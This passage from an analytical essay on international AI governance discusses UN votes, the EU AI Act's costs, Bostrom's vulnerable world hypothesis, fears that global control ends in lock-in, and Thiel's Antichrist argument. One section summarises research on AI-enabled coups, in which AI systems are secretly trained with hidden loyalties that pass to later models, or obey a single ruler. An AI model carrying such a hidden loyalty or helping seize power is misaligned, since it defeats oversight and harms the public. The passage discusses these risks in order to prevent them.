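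| February 2026 | Appointment of the panel's members | 117 | 2 | 2 |
| November 2026 | Russian draft on both bodies (committee stage) | 79 | 57 | 47 |

The 57 votes against the Russian draft do not show that more governments are adopting the American position. The European Union, Canada and Australia had all welcomed the panel in February. In November the EU complained that the draft tried to influence a separate UN process before talks had properly begun, and Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Some of the draft's supporters also wanted limits, including Mexico, which voted for it but asked other governments to respect the existing mandates.

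### Countries that want a seat

For countries without a frontier laboratory, sovereignty can be a reason to join international bodies. A small country can pass its own AI laws, but it has little control over foreign companies whose decisions affect its people. It gains influence mainly by acting with other countries. Spain's delegate told the General Assembly in February that AI "demands governance frameworks that no State can build by itself".

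Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capability as concentrated mainly in the United States and China. The UN panel found that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has roughly 15%. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) cites a UN advisory body's finding that 118 of the 193 member states, mostly poorer ones, had no representation in seven major AI governance initiatives.

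These governments mostly want help. Before the Geneva meeting, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning investment in skills, data and computing power, while most other groups put safety first. Zambia abstained in November because nobody had secured funds for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the next Dialogue. A UN majority that puts capacity-building first is unlikely to strangle AI development. It is also unlikely to stop anyone from building superintelligence, as people who want a UN ban hope it will.

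China has taken up the cause of developing countries. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council in September 2026 that AI should not become "rich countries' and rich people's game", and accused certain major powers of seeking "digital hegemony". Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries had signed its founding agreement by the end of July 2026. Its planned headquarters is in Shanghai. In October 2026 China published a plan called the Xiong'an Vision, which calls for rules centred on the UN and more open-source cooperation with developing countries.

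American officials distrust these proposals, with some reason. CSIS thinks the Chinese Communist Party sees UN governance as a way to blunt America's lead and win influence abroad. Rules written by international consensus would dilute American standards, and China's complaints about "technological barriers" are aimed at American export controls. But CSIS also judges that Washington's refusal reinforces a leadership vacuum that China appears ready to fill, so fear of Chinese influence is at least as good a reason to take part as to stay out.

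The heads of two American AI companies also want more international oversight than their government does. At the Security Council, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, and international reporting of serious incidents.

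### The European Union's AI Act

The best available test of supranational AI regulation is the AI Act, which has been law in the EU's 27 countries since August 2024. It bans a few uses, such as some kinds of social scoring, and places strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants. Separate duties apply to general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The EU allows such training under supervision, whereas MIRI's draft treaty would prohibit training at a tenth of that level.

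On 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order the developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and no member state can veto the fine.

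The EU's powers under its AI Act are real but limited. A company can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel or reduce it. The Act does not cover AI that governments use only for military or national security purposes. A member state can leave the EU, as Britain did in 2020. Americans have a stronger sovereignty complaint against the EU than against the UN, because the Act binds American companies and no American voted for it, though those companies can avoid it by not selling in the EU.

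In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards that companies need to comply were not ready. The resulting law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force in July 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it moves the start of the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The Omnibus also bans AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate imagery from December 2026.

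The delay counts against the idea that a supranational regulator only ever increases its control. It also supports Kratsios's complaint about bureaucracy, because EU legislators had set deadlines before anyone had written the standards.

European critics had pressed for changes well before that. In September 2024, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report for the Commission on Europe's competitiveness. He counted about 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators of digital networks. He objected to laws that dictate business practices in advance to prevent possible harm, citing the AI Act's compute threshold, which some leading models had already passed. But a year later he said the Act's first rules had taken effect without major complications, and asked to pause only the high-risk stage.

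In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year delay to the main duties in the EU's AI Act. They eventually got most of what they wanted on high-risk uses, but the duties on general-purpose models began that August as planned.

Meta, the American owner of Facebook, refused to sign the code of practice that the European Commission offered developers as a way to show compliance with the AI Act, though it must still obey the Act. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code went far beyond the Act. He expected it to hold back the development of frontier models in Europe and the European companies that build on them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, so several of Meta's main competitors evidently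 found the code bearable.

### What the European rules cost

Because the high-risk rules have not yet taken effect, every figure for their total cost is a forecast. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. Verifying compliance could add €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to about 5% to 9% of the system's value.

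The burden is much heavier for a small company with no quality management system, the set of documented procedures that the Act requires. According to the study behind the Commission's estimates, setting one up costs €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it costs about €71,000 a year. A large company can spread this cost over many products, and a maker of medical devices already has such a system. A start-up whose only product is worth €170,000 would pay more than that for the procedures.

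The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes strict technology rules, used the same study to reach a far larger total. Its *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) estimated that the act would cost €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Researchers who had worked on the study replied that the costs apply only to high-risk systems, perhaps a tenth of the market, and that many companies already do some of the required work.

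The best-measured evidence comes from an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data in the EU since 2018. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) found that after the law took effect, the number of venture deals in young EU technology companies fell by about a quarter relative to the United States. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández, Li and colleagues, 2024) used records from a large cloud-computing provider and found that EU firms cut the data they stored by 26% relative to similar American firms, as if the law had made data 20% more expensive.

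Both studies give good reason to think that broad technology rules have economic costs. But the GDPR applies to almost every business that handles personal data, while the AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to a handful of very large developers. The study of venture deals covers only the GDPR's first months, when companies were least sure what the law required. It also cannot show how many of the missing deals moved to other countries and how many never happened.

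Simple comparisons of investment are even weaker evidence that regulation holds back AI investment. Britain is outside the EU and has no equivalent of the AI Act, yet Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* puts its private AI investment in 2024 at $4.5 billion, compared with $109.1 billion in the United States. Draghi's report attributes much of Europe's weakness to its divided markets and scarce venture capital. By his figures, EU funds raise only 5% of the world's venture capital and American funds raise 52%, a gap that was already wide before the AI Act.

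## Could global control of AI end in tyranny?

Other opponents of global rules have developed Kratsios's warning about tyranny in much more detail. They reason that an authority strong enough to stop dangerous AI everywhere would also be strong enough to rule everyone, and that no outside country would be left to resist it or take in refugees. If no one could ever overthrow it, the result would be lock-in, a political order that people can no longer change. Peter Thiel gives this fear a religious form. The secular critics mostly respond to Nick Bostrom, who made the best-known argument for such an authority.

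### Bostrom's urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones do moderate harm or bring mixed results. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided black balls through luck rather than care, and it cannot undo an invention.

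His main example is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. In his version, anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Secrecy would fail, because scientists in other countries would soon make the same discovery. Governments could ban glass, but pieces of it would lie around for years. If even one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, that would be about 8,000 people worldwide, enough to end civilisation.

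The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". He gives this condition three features:

- States cannot watch people closely enough to stop every serious crime before it happens.
- Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
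- People and governments have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade, so the hypothesis covers disasters well short of extinction. He does not claim that the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

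| Bostrom's scenario | How the disaster happens | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes | Individuals or small groups can destroy cities | Preventive policing in every country |
| Safe first strike | Whichever power attacks first escapes serious harm | Global governance |
| Worse global warming | Vast numbers of people each do a little damage for their own benefit | Global governance, sometimes with more policing |
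| Surprising strangelets | A physics experiment accidentally destroys the planet | More caution from everyone able to run the experiment |

He considers gentler remedies, such as changing people's motives, and finds them too weak. He estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers would reduce the danger from something like easy nukes by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to ruin civilisation with a future technology, and the number might be anywhere from one to a hundred thousand. If every power of ten in that range is equally likely, halving the attackers helps only when the number required lies between the new total and the old one. The chance of that is about 6%, because a factor of two covers about 0.3 of the five powers of ten in the range.

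That leaves Bostrom with two general remedies. Under preventive policing, each state could intercept almost anyone who began to prepare an act of mass destruction. He illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. AI programs examine the recordings, and officers review anything suspicious and can send a drone or a police unit. He calculates that this would cost $140 a person each year, less than 1% of world output.

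Global governance would deal with states. An institution with enough power could order every country to dismantle its nuclear weapons and send in inspectors, and it might keep some of the weapons itself to deter cheating. It could also compel governments to police their own people. A country that refused because its constitution protects privacy would be a danger to everyone else, much like a failed state that shelters terrorists. Bostrom adds that, for the purposes of his hypothesis, one dominant superpower could fill the same role.

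In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom does not say that humanity should build global surveillance or a world government. He deliberately says little about the drawbacks, which he considers well known, but those he lists are serious. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. A world government would be a single point of failure, because if a harmful ideology captured it, "it could be game over for political progress". But he also sees a risk in waiting, since governments might have only days to act after a dangerous discovery, so the surveillance system would have to exist beforehand. He calls a system that stands ready but unused "turnkey totalitarianism", and accepts that building one is risky even if nobody intends to use it. He suggests designing it to work only when several independent parties give permission.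 He would start with narrower measures, such as closer monitoring of biology laboratories.

### How much surveillance AI control would need

Bostrom's Panopticon is a defence against technologies that anybody can use, but only a few companies can afford to build frontier AI so far. Bostrom puts the race to superintelligence in the same category as safe first strike. The leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone who takes bigger risks. Removing that pressure would require a few governments to agree and their inspectors to watch data centres, but nobody would need to wear a camera, as people would in the Panopticon.

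However, surveillance could grow. If the computation needed to train a given model keeps falling to a third each year, the rate used in MIRI's draft treaty, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take only about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ in ten years. A single H100 chip, at 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, could do that in under five hours. Inspectors would then have to find every powerful chip on Earth instead of a few hundred large buildings. The draft's ban on research that reduces the computation needed for training would slow this trend, but only if governments also monitored researchers.

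A halt lasting decades would therefore become more intrusive over time, and opponents are right to judge it by its later years. This objection is weak against a one-year pause, because the figures would change only by a factor of three in that time.

### Why a world tyranny might last

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, wrote the standard account of the danger, "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom co-edited. In a 2005 preview on the economics blog Econlib, Caplan observed that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Hitler's ended in military defeat after less than thirteen years. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China began to return to normal life after Mao's death. Caplan asked whether totalitarianism is inherently short-lived or whether these regimes were short-lived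 by accident.

He thinks they were largely accidental. Some regimes softened because a dictator died and the next leaders were less committed to the cause. Others faced rival states that could defeat them in war and whose greater prosperity their own people could see. Refugees also put pressure on such regimes. About three million people left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. When Hungary opened its border in 1989, thousands more escaped, which helped bring down the East German regime within months.

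A world state would have no rival to fight, no freer country for its subjects to envy and no border for them to cross. Its only remaining problem would be succession, which Caplan expected technology to ease too, for example by prolonging a dictator's life. A regime can apparently also solve that problem without new technology. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948 and has twice passed power from father to son, despite having a much richer and freer South Korea next door. Rivals don't guarantee that a tyranny will fall, but its subjects have even less hope without them.

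In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Clare (2024) considers how advanced AI could remove these weaknesses. It could give one regime a decisive military and economic advantage over its rivals and help its police find dissenters. A dictator could also build his ideology and aims into an AI system that would carry on after his death. Clare still thinks a single totalitarian power is unlikely to dominate the world.

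The law professor Ilya Somin argues in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* that even a democratic world government would remove some protection from harmful policies. He supports globalisation, unlike the nationalists who usually lead the opposition to world government. People harmed by a country's policies can "vote with their feet" by moving elsewhere, he says, but nobody could leave a world state. He also expects voters, who already know little about national policy, to know even less about a world government's policies.

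In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord counts a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe. He describes three kinds: one that a small group forces on everyone else, one that nobody wants but nobody can change, and one that people choose by mistake, such as a world that gives up technological progress altogether. The third kind matters for AI policy because it could arise without a tyrant. If future generations never reconsidered a popular worldwide ban on AI, humanity could lose most of what it might have achieved.

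### What Bostrom's critics add

Thierer, who rejects worldwide surveillance outright, expects governments to manage with "adhocracy" instead, meaning solutions that they put together as problems arise.

Robin Hanson, a colleague of Caplan's at George Mason, criticised a draft of Bostrom's article in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argued that a writer who looks for new benefits of strong government should look just as hard for new dangers. He also doubted that small groups are becoming more destructive, and had never seen a data series that showed this. He cited the futurist Anders Sandberg, who had found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. Hanson did not reject governance, but he wanted better institutions first, so that people could have its benefits without the harm.

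Sandberg's finding is useful evidence about guns and bombs, but an old trend may not continue when a new technology arrives. The finding also has little bearing on the race between large AI developers, where the danger comes from a few powerful organisations.

Hanson also objects that a world government might destroy itself. In *World Government Risks Collective Suicide*, another Overcoming Bias post, he compares a government to a person whose mood changes every month. To live 83 years, that person must get through about a thousand months without once becoming suicidal. A central power with a 0.1% chance of destroying itself each year would have only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. In a world of many powers, others would replace one that destroyed itself.

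Having several independent powers protects humanity only if one can destroy itself without killing the others. If a superintelligence that escaped one laboratory would kill everyone, each additional independent developer would add to the risk. Ten developers with a 1% risk each would together carry a risk of about 9.6%. A reader of Hanson's post raised the same problem about nuclear weapons, and suggested that a world government could reduce the number of people able to start a war that kills everyone. The reader added that governments have safeguards against sudden changes of mood. In the United States, for example, a new political mood has to last for years before it controls Congress.

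Hanson later conceded that a world government of any present kind would probably be incompetent, meet strong resistance and soon collapse. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, another Overcoming Bias post, he worries about a capable one with the wrong goals. His example uses futarchy, a system he invented in which voters choose goals and betting markets predict which policies will achieve them. A futarchy whose goal was to last as long as possible while keeping residents content might suppress every rival and let humanity dwindle comfortably to extinction. Hanson's concession would be less reassuring if powerful AI could make a world government that competent.

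A reader of Maxwell Tabarrok's essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* objected that it was unfair to Bostrom, who analyses global surveillance without advocating it and never calls it a cure for every technological risk. The reader is right that Bostrom doesn't advocate it. But Bostrom does write that surveillance and global governance together would be enough to stabilise most vulnerabilities, so Tabarrok was responding to a real and very broad claim. Another reader commented that good vaccines or protective equipment could stop an engineered disease without mass surveillance. That weakens the case for mass surveillance wherever such a defence exists, though nobody has an equivalent defence against a superintelligence that escapes control.

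Hopes for world government are much older than this dispute. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, points out that Bertrand Russell saw a single world government as the foundation for equality and individual freedom, not as a threat to them. Sundaram thinks the choice between central control and leaving scientists alone is too narrow, because scientists also govern themselves. Her best-known example is the 1975 Asilomar conference. After biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked colleagues to postpone some experiments, and as far as anyone knows, everyone did. About 150 molecular biologists then met in California and agreed on safety rules, which became the basis for much of the later regulation.

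Asilomar shows that a pause doesn't always need police. But the conference's organisers left biological warfare off the agenda, and by then the Soviet Union had already begun its secret biological weapons programme. The scientists who restrained themselves wanted to be careful, and supporters of global control worry mainly about people who don't.

### Weighing extinction against lock-in

Strong control could lower the risk of extinction and raise the risk of a permanent tyranny. Whether it is worthwhile depends on both changes and on how bad the tyranny would be:

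control is worthwhile if ΔE > b × ΔL

Here ΔE is the fall in the probability of extinction, ΔL is the rise in the probability of lock-in, and b is how bad lock-in is compared with extinction. If the two are equally bad, b is 1, and a 6-point fall in extinction risk outweighs a 3-point rise in lock-in risk, but a 1-point fall does not.

| Fall in extinction risk | Change in lock-in risk | Badness of lock-in (extinction = 1) | Is control worthwhile? |
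|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | Up 3 points | 1 | Yes, because 6 > 3 |
| 1 point | Up 3 points | 1 | No, because 1 < 3 |
| 1 point | Up 3 points | 0.25 | Yes, because 1 > 0.75 |
| 6 points | Up 3 points | 2.5 | No, because 6 < 7.5 |
| 1 point | Down 1 point | 1 | Yes, because both risks fall |

People can reasonably disagree about b, the badness of tyranny relative to extinction. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive will choose a low value, because extinction kills all of them and most would survive a tyranny. A tyranny that eventually collapses is also less bad than one that lasts forever. But a regime that tortured its subjects for thousands of years might be worse than extinction, which would put b above 1. Ord calls both outcomes existential catastrophes, but that does not imply they are equally bad.

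Caplan's figures give a rough idea of ΔL. On Econlib (2008), he quoted his estimate of a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. In the chapter itself, he also put the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and 25% if it falls to one. Since a world tyranny requires a single state, the 5% and 25% figures together imply about a 20% chance that a world state of some kind will appear.

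On these numbers, moving from many countries to one adds about 25 points to the risk of lock-in. If b is 1, meaning lock-in is as bad as extinction, the AI risk estimates in the usual surveys are too low to justify the move, since even the mean estimate among AI researchers is 18.3%. If b is 0.25, a world state would need to lower the extinction risk by more than 6 points.

A treaty among independent countries adds to Caplan's risk only by making a world state more likely. If it raised that chance by ten percentage points, which seems high, the risk of lock-in would rise by a quarter of that, or 2.5 points. An opponent who quotes Caplan against a treaty therefore has to show that the treaty would lead to a world state.

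All these figures share the weakness that Narayanan and Kapoor found in forecasts of AI doom. Caplan admitted he was guessing, and the 80,000 Hours profile uses a "highly simplified calculation" to put the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%. Historians can study how the many past tyrannies began and ended, which nobody can do for an escaped superintelligence, but none of those tyrannies was worldwide. Anyone who rejects the 10% estimate of AI catastrophe as made up cannot consistently treat Caplan's 5% as a fact.

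### From inspectors to a world state

Opponents fear that governments will first accept inspectors, then let the inspecting body issue binding orders, and finally give it the force to impose them. Existing institutions provide some evidence about each step.

The IAEA has existed since 1957 and has not become a government. Even its wider powers of inspection apply only in countries that accept them. It has no troops, and when North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002, the agency could do little except report it. The United States had proposed a much stronger body in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have controlled dangerous nuclear work, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of violators. According to Bostrom, most scientists on the American bomb project favoured proposals of this sort. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and the authority was never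 created.

The European Union is better evidence for the opponents. It began in the early 1950s as a body that managed coal and steel for six countries, and it now makes binding law for 27. Member states had to approve each new treaty, but after French and Dutch voters rejected a proposed constitution in 2005, governments put much of its content into the Treaty of Lisbon. Even so, after more than seventy years the EU has no army of its own, and Britain was able to leave.

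Powerful members can also stop an institution from growing. The World Trade Organization's appeals body could issue binding rulings, but the United States blocked new appointments, and in December 2019 the body was left with too few judges to hear a case. An AI body that depended on American and Chinese consent would have the same weakness.

A federation can become a state that no member may leave. Thirteen colonies formed a loose American union in 1781 and replaced it with a much stronger federal government within a decade. When southern states tried to secede in 1861, that government defeated them in a war. But the American states already shared a language, a recent war against Britain and similar institutions. Governments as different as those of the United States and China are far less likely to merge by accident, although two such powers might agree to dominate everyone else.

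Nuclear history is a poor guide in one respect, because the IAEA never had nuclear weapons to use against a government that defied it. A body that held the only superintelligence might be able to compel every state, whatever its founding treaty allowed. The risk of lock-in therefore depends heavily on whether an international body only forbids dangerous AI or also builds it.

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the White House in 2025, objected to the ban proposed in that October's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which would last until superintelligence was shown to be safe. He argued that nobody could show this without doing some of the building, so the ban would require an authorised place to do it. The obvious candidate is a consortium of governments, which already control armies and police forces. Ball thought giving them a monopoly would be a very dangerous way to create the technology.

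The idea is plausible, because OpenAI's 2023 proposal mentioned a joint government project as one possible way to coordinate development. Supporters of a ban can reply that researchers could first learn a great deal about safety from weaker systems, and that rival governments inside a joint project would watch one another. Bostrom's idea of requiring several independent permissions could also help. These replies don't remove the problem Ball raises, since rivals can also collude, but that problem applies mainly to a ban that ends in a single official project. A temporary limit on training would not create such a monopoly if several developers continued afterwards.

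### Tyranny without a world authority

Lock-in might also happen without regulation. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a small group seize power even if there were no international regulator.

Anyone who seizes power today needs many people to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take over the government in Moscow, but the coup collapsed within days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Davidson and colleagues worry that AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse. They identify three ways in which this could happen:

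- A head of state could replace people in the army and civil service with AI systems that obey only him.
- An insider at an AI company could secretly train systems to serve him, and these systems could pass the hidden loyalty on to the models they help to build, including those used by the army.
- The leaders of one project could have sole use of systems that far outperform people at strategy, hacking or weapons design, and use them before anyone else had a defence.

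A national coup would not by itself create a world tyranny, because other countries would remain. But the rivals Caplan relies on would help much less if the usurper's AI gave him a decisive military advantage. Control of AI is also already concentrated, since the United States has most of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers and a few companies build the best models.

So ΔL in the formula has to compare regulation with what would happen without it, not with a world in which power stays dispersed. If the lock-in risk is 4% without rules and 3% with them, regulation lowers both dangers, as in the last row of the table. No one has measured either figure, but an opponent who counts the danger of a tyrannical regulator also has to count the danger of a tyrannical company or president.

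Davidson and colleagues recommend measures that are mostly national and fairly light. They say AI developers should train their models to refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders check the models for hidden loyalties, and disclose what their systems can do. Governments should require these steps, and should buy military AI from more than one supplier so that no single person can command enough of it to seize power. A libertarian who fears lock-in has good reason to support such rules, including the audits and disclosure that many opponents of regulation resist.

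The same analysis counts against some proposals for strict control. Licensing rules that left only one or two companies building the most advanced AI would give their leaders the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear, and a single government project would give it to a head of state. Those companies or that project would need outside auditors at least as much as today's companies do, because no competing laboratory would be able to recognise what their systems were doing.

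## What is Peter Thiel's argument about the Antichrist?

Peter Thiel fears the same kind of permanent world tyranny as the secular critics, but he describes it in biblical terms. In the New Testament, the Antichrist is a deceiver who opposes Christ before the end of the world, and Christians have often portrayed him as the last ruler of a worldwide empire. Thiel thinks such a ruler could take power today by promising to protect people from nuclear war, climate change or AI.

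Thiel cofounded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, and he was the first outside investor in Facebook. He has made his case since 2024 in long interviews, in closed lectures in San Francisco and Rome, and in two essays written with Sam Wolfe for the American religious magazine First Things, *Voyages to the End of the World* (2025) and *The Pope and the Antichrist* (2026). Most of his reasoning about technology and government is in the interviews. The essays are mainly about novels and popes, and outsiders know the lectures only from leaks and press reports.

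### From fear to a world state

The argument starts with René Girard, a French literary scholar at Stanford who became Thiel's friend. Girard thought that people copy one another's desires and so become rivals, and that communities have usually ended the resulting violence by uniting against a scapegoat. In his view, Christianity weakened this remedy by taking the victim's side, while weapons grew more powerful. Thiel said in October 2024, in the first of two interviews recorded by the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, that Girard read the Bible's prophecies of the end of the world as a forecast of what people would do with such weapons, without any help from God. Before 1945 hardly anyone believed that people could destroy the world. Thiel mentioned a liberal theologian of about 1780 who recommended apocalyptic writings partly for amusement.

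Thiel does not dismiss the warnings about AI. He told the interviewer that if he had to score Silicon Valley's debate, "the effective altruists are winning the argument". Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them campaign on AI risk. Thiel thinks talk of a godlike machine is partly nonsense, but he worries about drones that choose their own targets and about an arms race with China. His case therefore does not depend on showing that the usual forecasts of doom are exaggerated.

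He then asks how a tyrant could win the consent of the whole world, and turns to two works of fiction from before the First World War. In a 1900 story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, the Antichrist is a brilliant humanitarian and pacifist who comes to rule a united Europe and then the world. He publishes a bestseller on universal peace and prosperity, and wins over most Christians by giving each church what it has always wanted. Robert Hugh Benson's novel *Lord of the World* has a similar ruler. In the second Hoover Institution interview, Thiel complained that neither author explains the takeover. In both works, people simply hear hypnotic speeches and submit. He thinks the atomic bomb supplies the missing explanation, because a modern Antichrist would talk about Armageddon, the Bible's final battle, until people were frightened enough to accept his protection.

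Thiel's model for talk of existential risk is *One World or None*, a 1946 film that called worldwide control of atomic energy a matter of life or death. He connects it with a verse in St Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians where people say "peace and safety" just before destruction comes. Thiel sees nothing wrong with peace and safety, but he thinks the slogan can win a ruler far more power when the alternative is the end of the world than it could have in 1750. The Nerd Reich's *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?* quotes him putting it more bluntly in a June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the New York Times, "You talk about existential risk nonstop."

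Thiel argues that the world state people accept out of fear would have to stop dangerous science everywhere. He cites Bostrom's work on global governance and policing, and says governments would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere" to stop people from programming AI. He treats Bostrom's analysis as a recommendation. He also overstates the monitoring required, as long as frontier training needs large data centres.

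Thiel says a society without growth would become more authoritarian, because people who can't get richer together fight over what there is. He thinks fear has already slowed science. By his estimate, there are about 100 times as many people with doctorates as in 1924, so even if science is advancing as fast as it did then, the average researcher achieves 99% less. He mentions other causes, including excessive regulation and a shortage of easy discoveries. He also concedes that slow progress may have been better than a race towards Armageddon, and wonders whether a world with flying cars would have destroyed itself by now. If so, fear has sometimes protected people, which makes it harder to treat every restriction motivated by fear as a step towards tyranny.

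The 1940s are the best test of the idea that fear leads to a world state. In the earlier essay in First Things, Thiel and Wolfe describe how the politician Wendell Willkie's *One World* became a huge bestseller in 1943 and how Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, agreed that lasting peace required world government. They describe President Kennedy's 1963 speech on peace as a revival of the same project. Yet the fear of the 1940s, which was as intense as any fear of AI today, produced no world government. Two months after Kennedy's speech, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but the Soviet Union remained a rival of the other two, and all three kept their weapons.

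In *Political Theology*, a February 2024 episode of the podcast Conversations with Tyler, Tyler Cowen argued to Thiel that the world was more likely to fall into disorder than to unite, since no single power could rule even the Middle East. Thiel replied that people had expected chaos after the attacks of September 2001 and had instead got the Patriot Act, which widened the American government's surveillance powers, and close tracking of money across borders. This is fair evidence that fear increases surveillance, but weaker evidence that it leads to a single world state, because national governments took most of the new powers.

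### The force that holds the Antichrist back

St Paul also mentions something that restrains the Antichrist until the appointed time, called the *katechon* in Greek. The Church has never defined what it refers to. Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who joined the Nazi party in 1933, thought that different political powers had been the katechon at different times. Thiel told Cowen that between 1949 and 1989 the katechon was anti-communism, which united many countries against a movement that wanted to rule the world.

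Thiel also sees that a restrainer can turn into the thing it restrains. After 1989, he says, anti-communism became a "new world order" that tried to govern the world itself. He also says the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg presents herself as a katechon against climate change, and that the Antichrist might come to power in the same way. He calls the United States a natural candidate for both katechon and Antichrist. So the concept gives little guidance on AI. Officials can claim to be restraining evil whether they regulate AI to prevent a catastrophe or block regulation to prevent a tyranny. Thiel himself advised Cowen not to put too much weight on the idea.

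Theologians who know Girard's work see a deeper problem. Reader Supported News' *The Real Stakes, and Real Story, of Peter Thiel's Antichrist Obsession*, a reposted Wired article, traces Thiel's interest in Schmitt to Wolfgang Palaver, an Austrian theologian who studied Schmitt as a critic. In the 1990s Palaver used Girard's theory to argue that Schmitt's politics, which depends on dividing friends from enemies, unites people in the same way as scapegoating, and that a katechon uses violence to hold back violence. Genealogies of Modernity's *On Not Counting on the Katechon, Part I* applies this criticism to Thiel, arguing that he makes a 22-year-old Swede the sum of all evil and that the katechon becomes the Antichrist's double, much as Girard's rivals come to resemble each other.

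Girard's followers do not have to share Thiel's politics, and Salmagundi's *From Philosophy to Power* argues that attempts to attribute those politics to Girard's ideas are unconvincing.

### What the two essays add

*Voyages to the End of the World* interprets four works of fiction. Thiel and Wolfe begin with Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis* (1626), in which sailors reach an island that a secretive college of scientists seems to govern. The college has machines and weapons that Europe lacks, and it decides which of its discoveries to publish. Thiel and Wolfe identify Joabin, a merchant who befriends the narrator, as the Antichrist, who will use science to conquer the world. They find a similar tyrant in the king of Jonathan Swift's flying island, Laputa, who blocks the sun over rebellious towns.

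The modern Antichrist figures that Thiel and Wolfe discuss rule through fear of science. In Alan Moore's comic *Watchmen*, a billionaire industrialist stages an alien attack on New York that kills millions, so that the United States and the Soviet Union will unite under a world government. In Eiichiro Oda's manga *One Piece*, a World Government has suppressed old technologies for eight centuries and orders the death of a scientist who reveals them. Thiel and Wolfe prefer Oda to Moore, because Moore gives the reader only a choice between a world state and nuclear war.

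Not all of these examples support the case against regulation. Bacon's college resembles a secret AI laboratory, with the best technology in the world and no outside inspectors, more than it resembles a safety regulator. The billionaire in *Watchmen* invents his threat, but Thiel grants that the dangers of nuclear weapons and AI are real, and exposing the people who warn of those dangers would not remove them.

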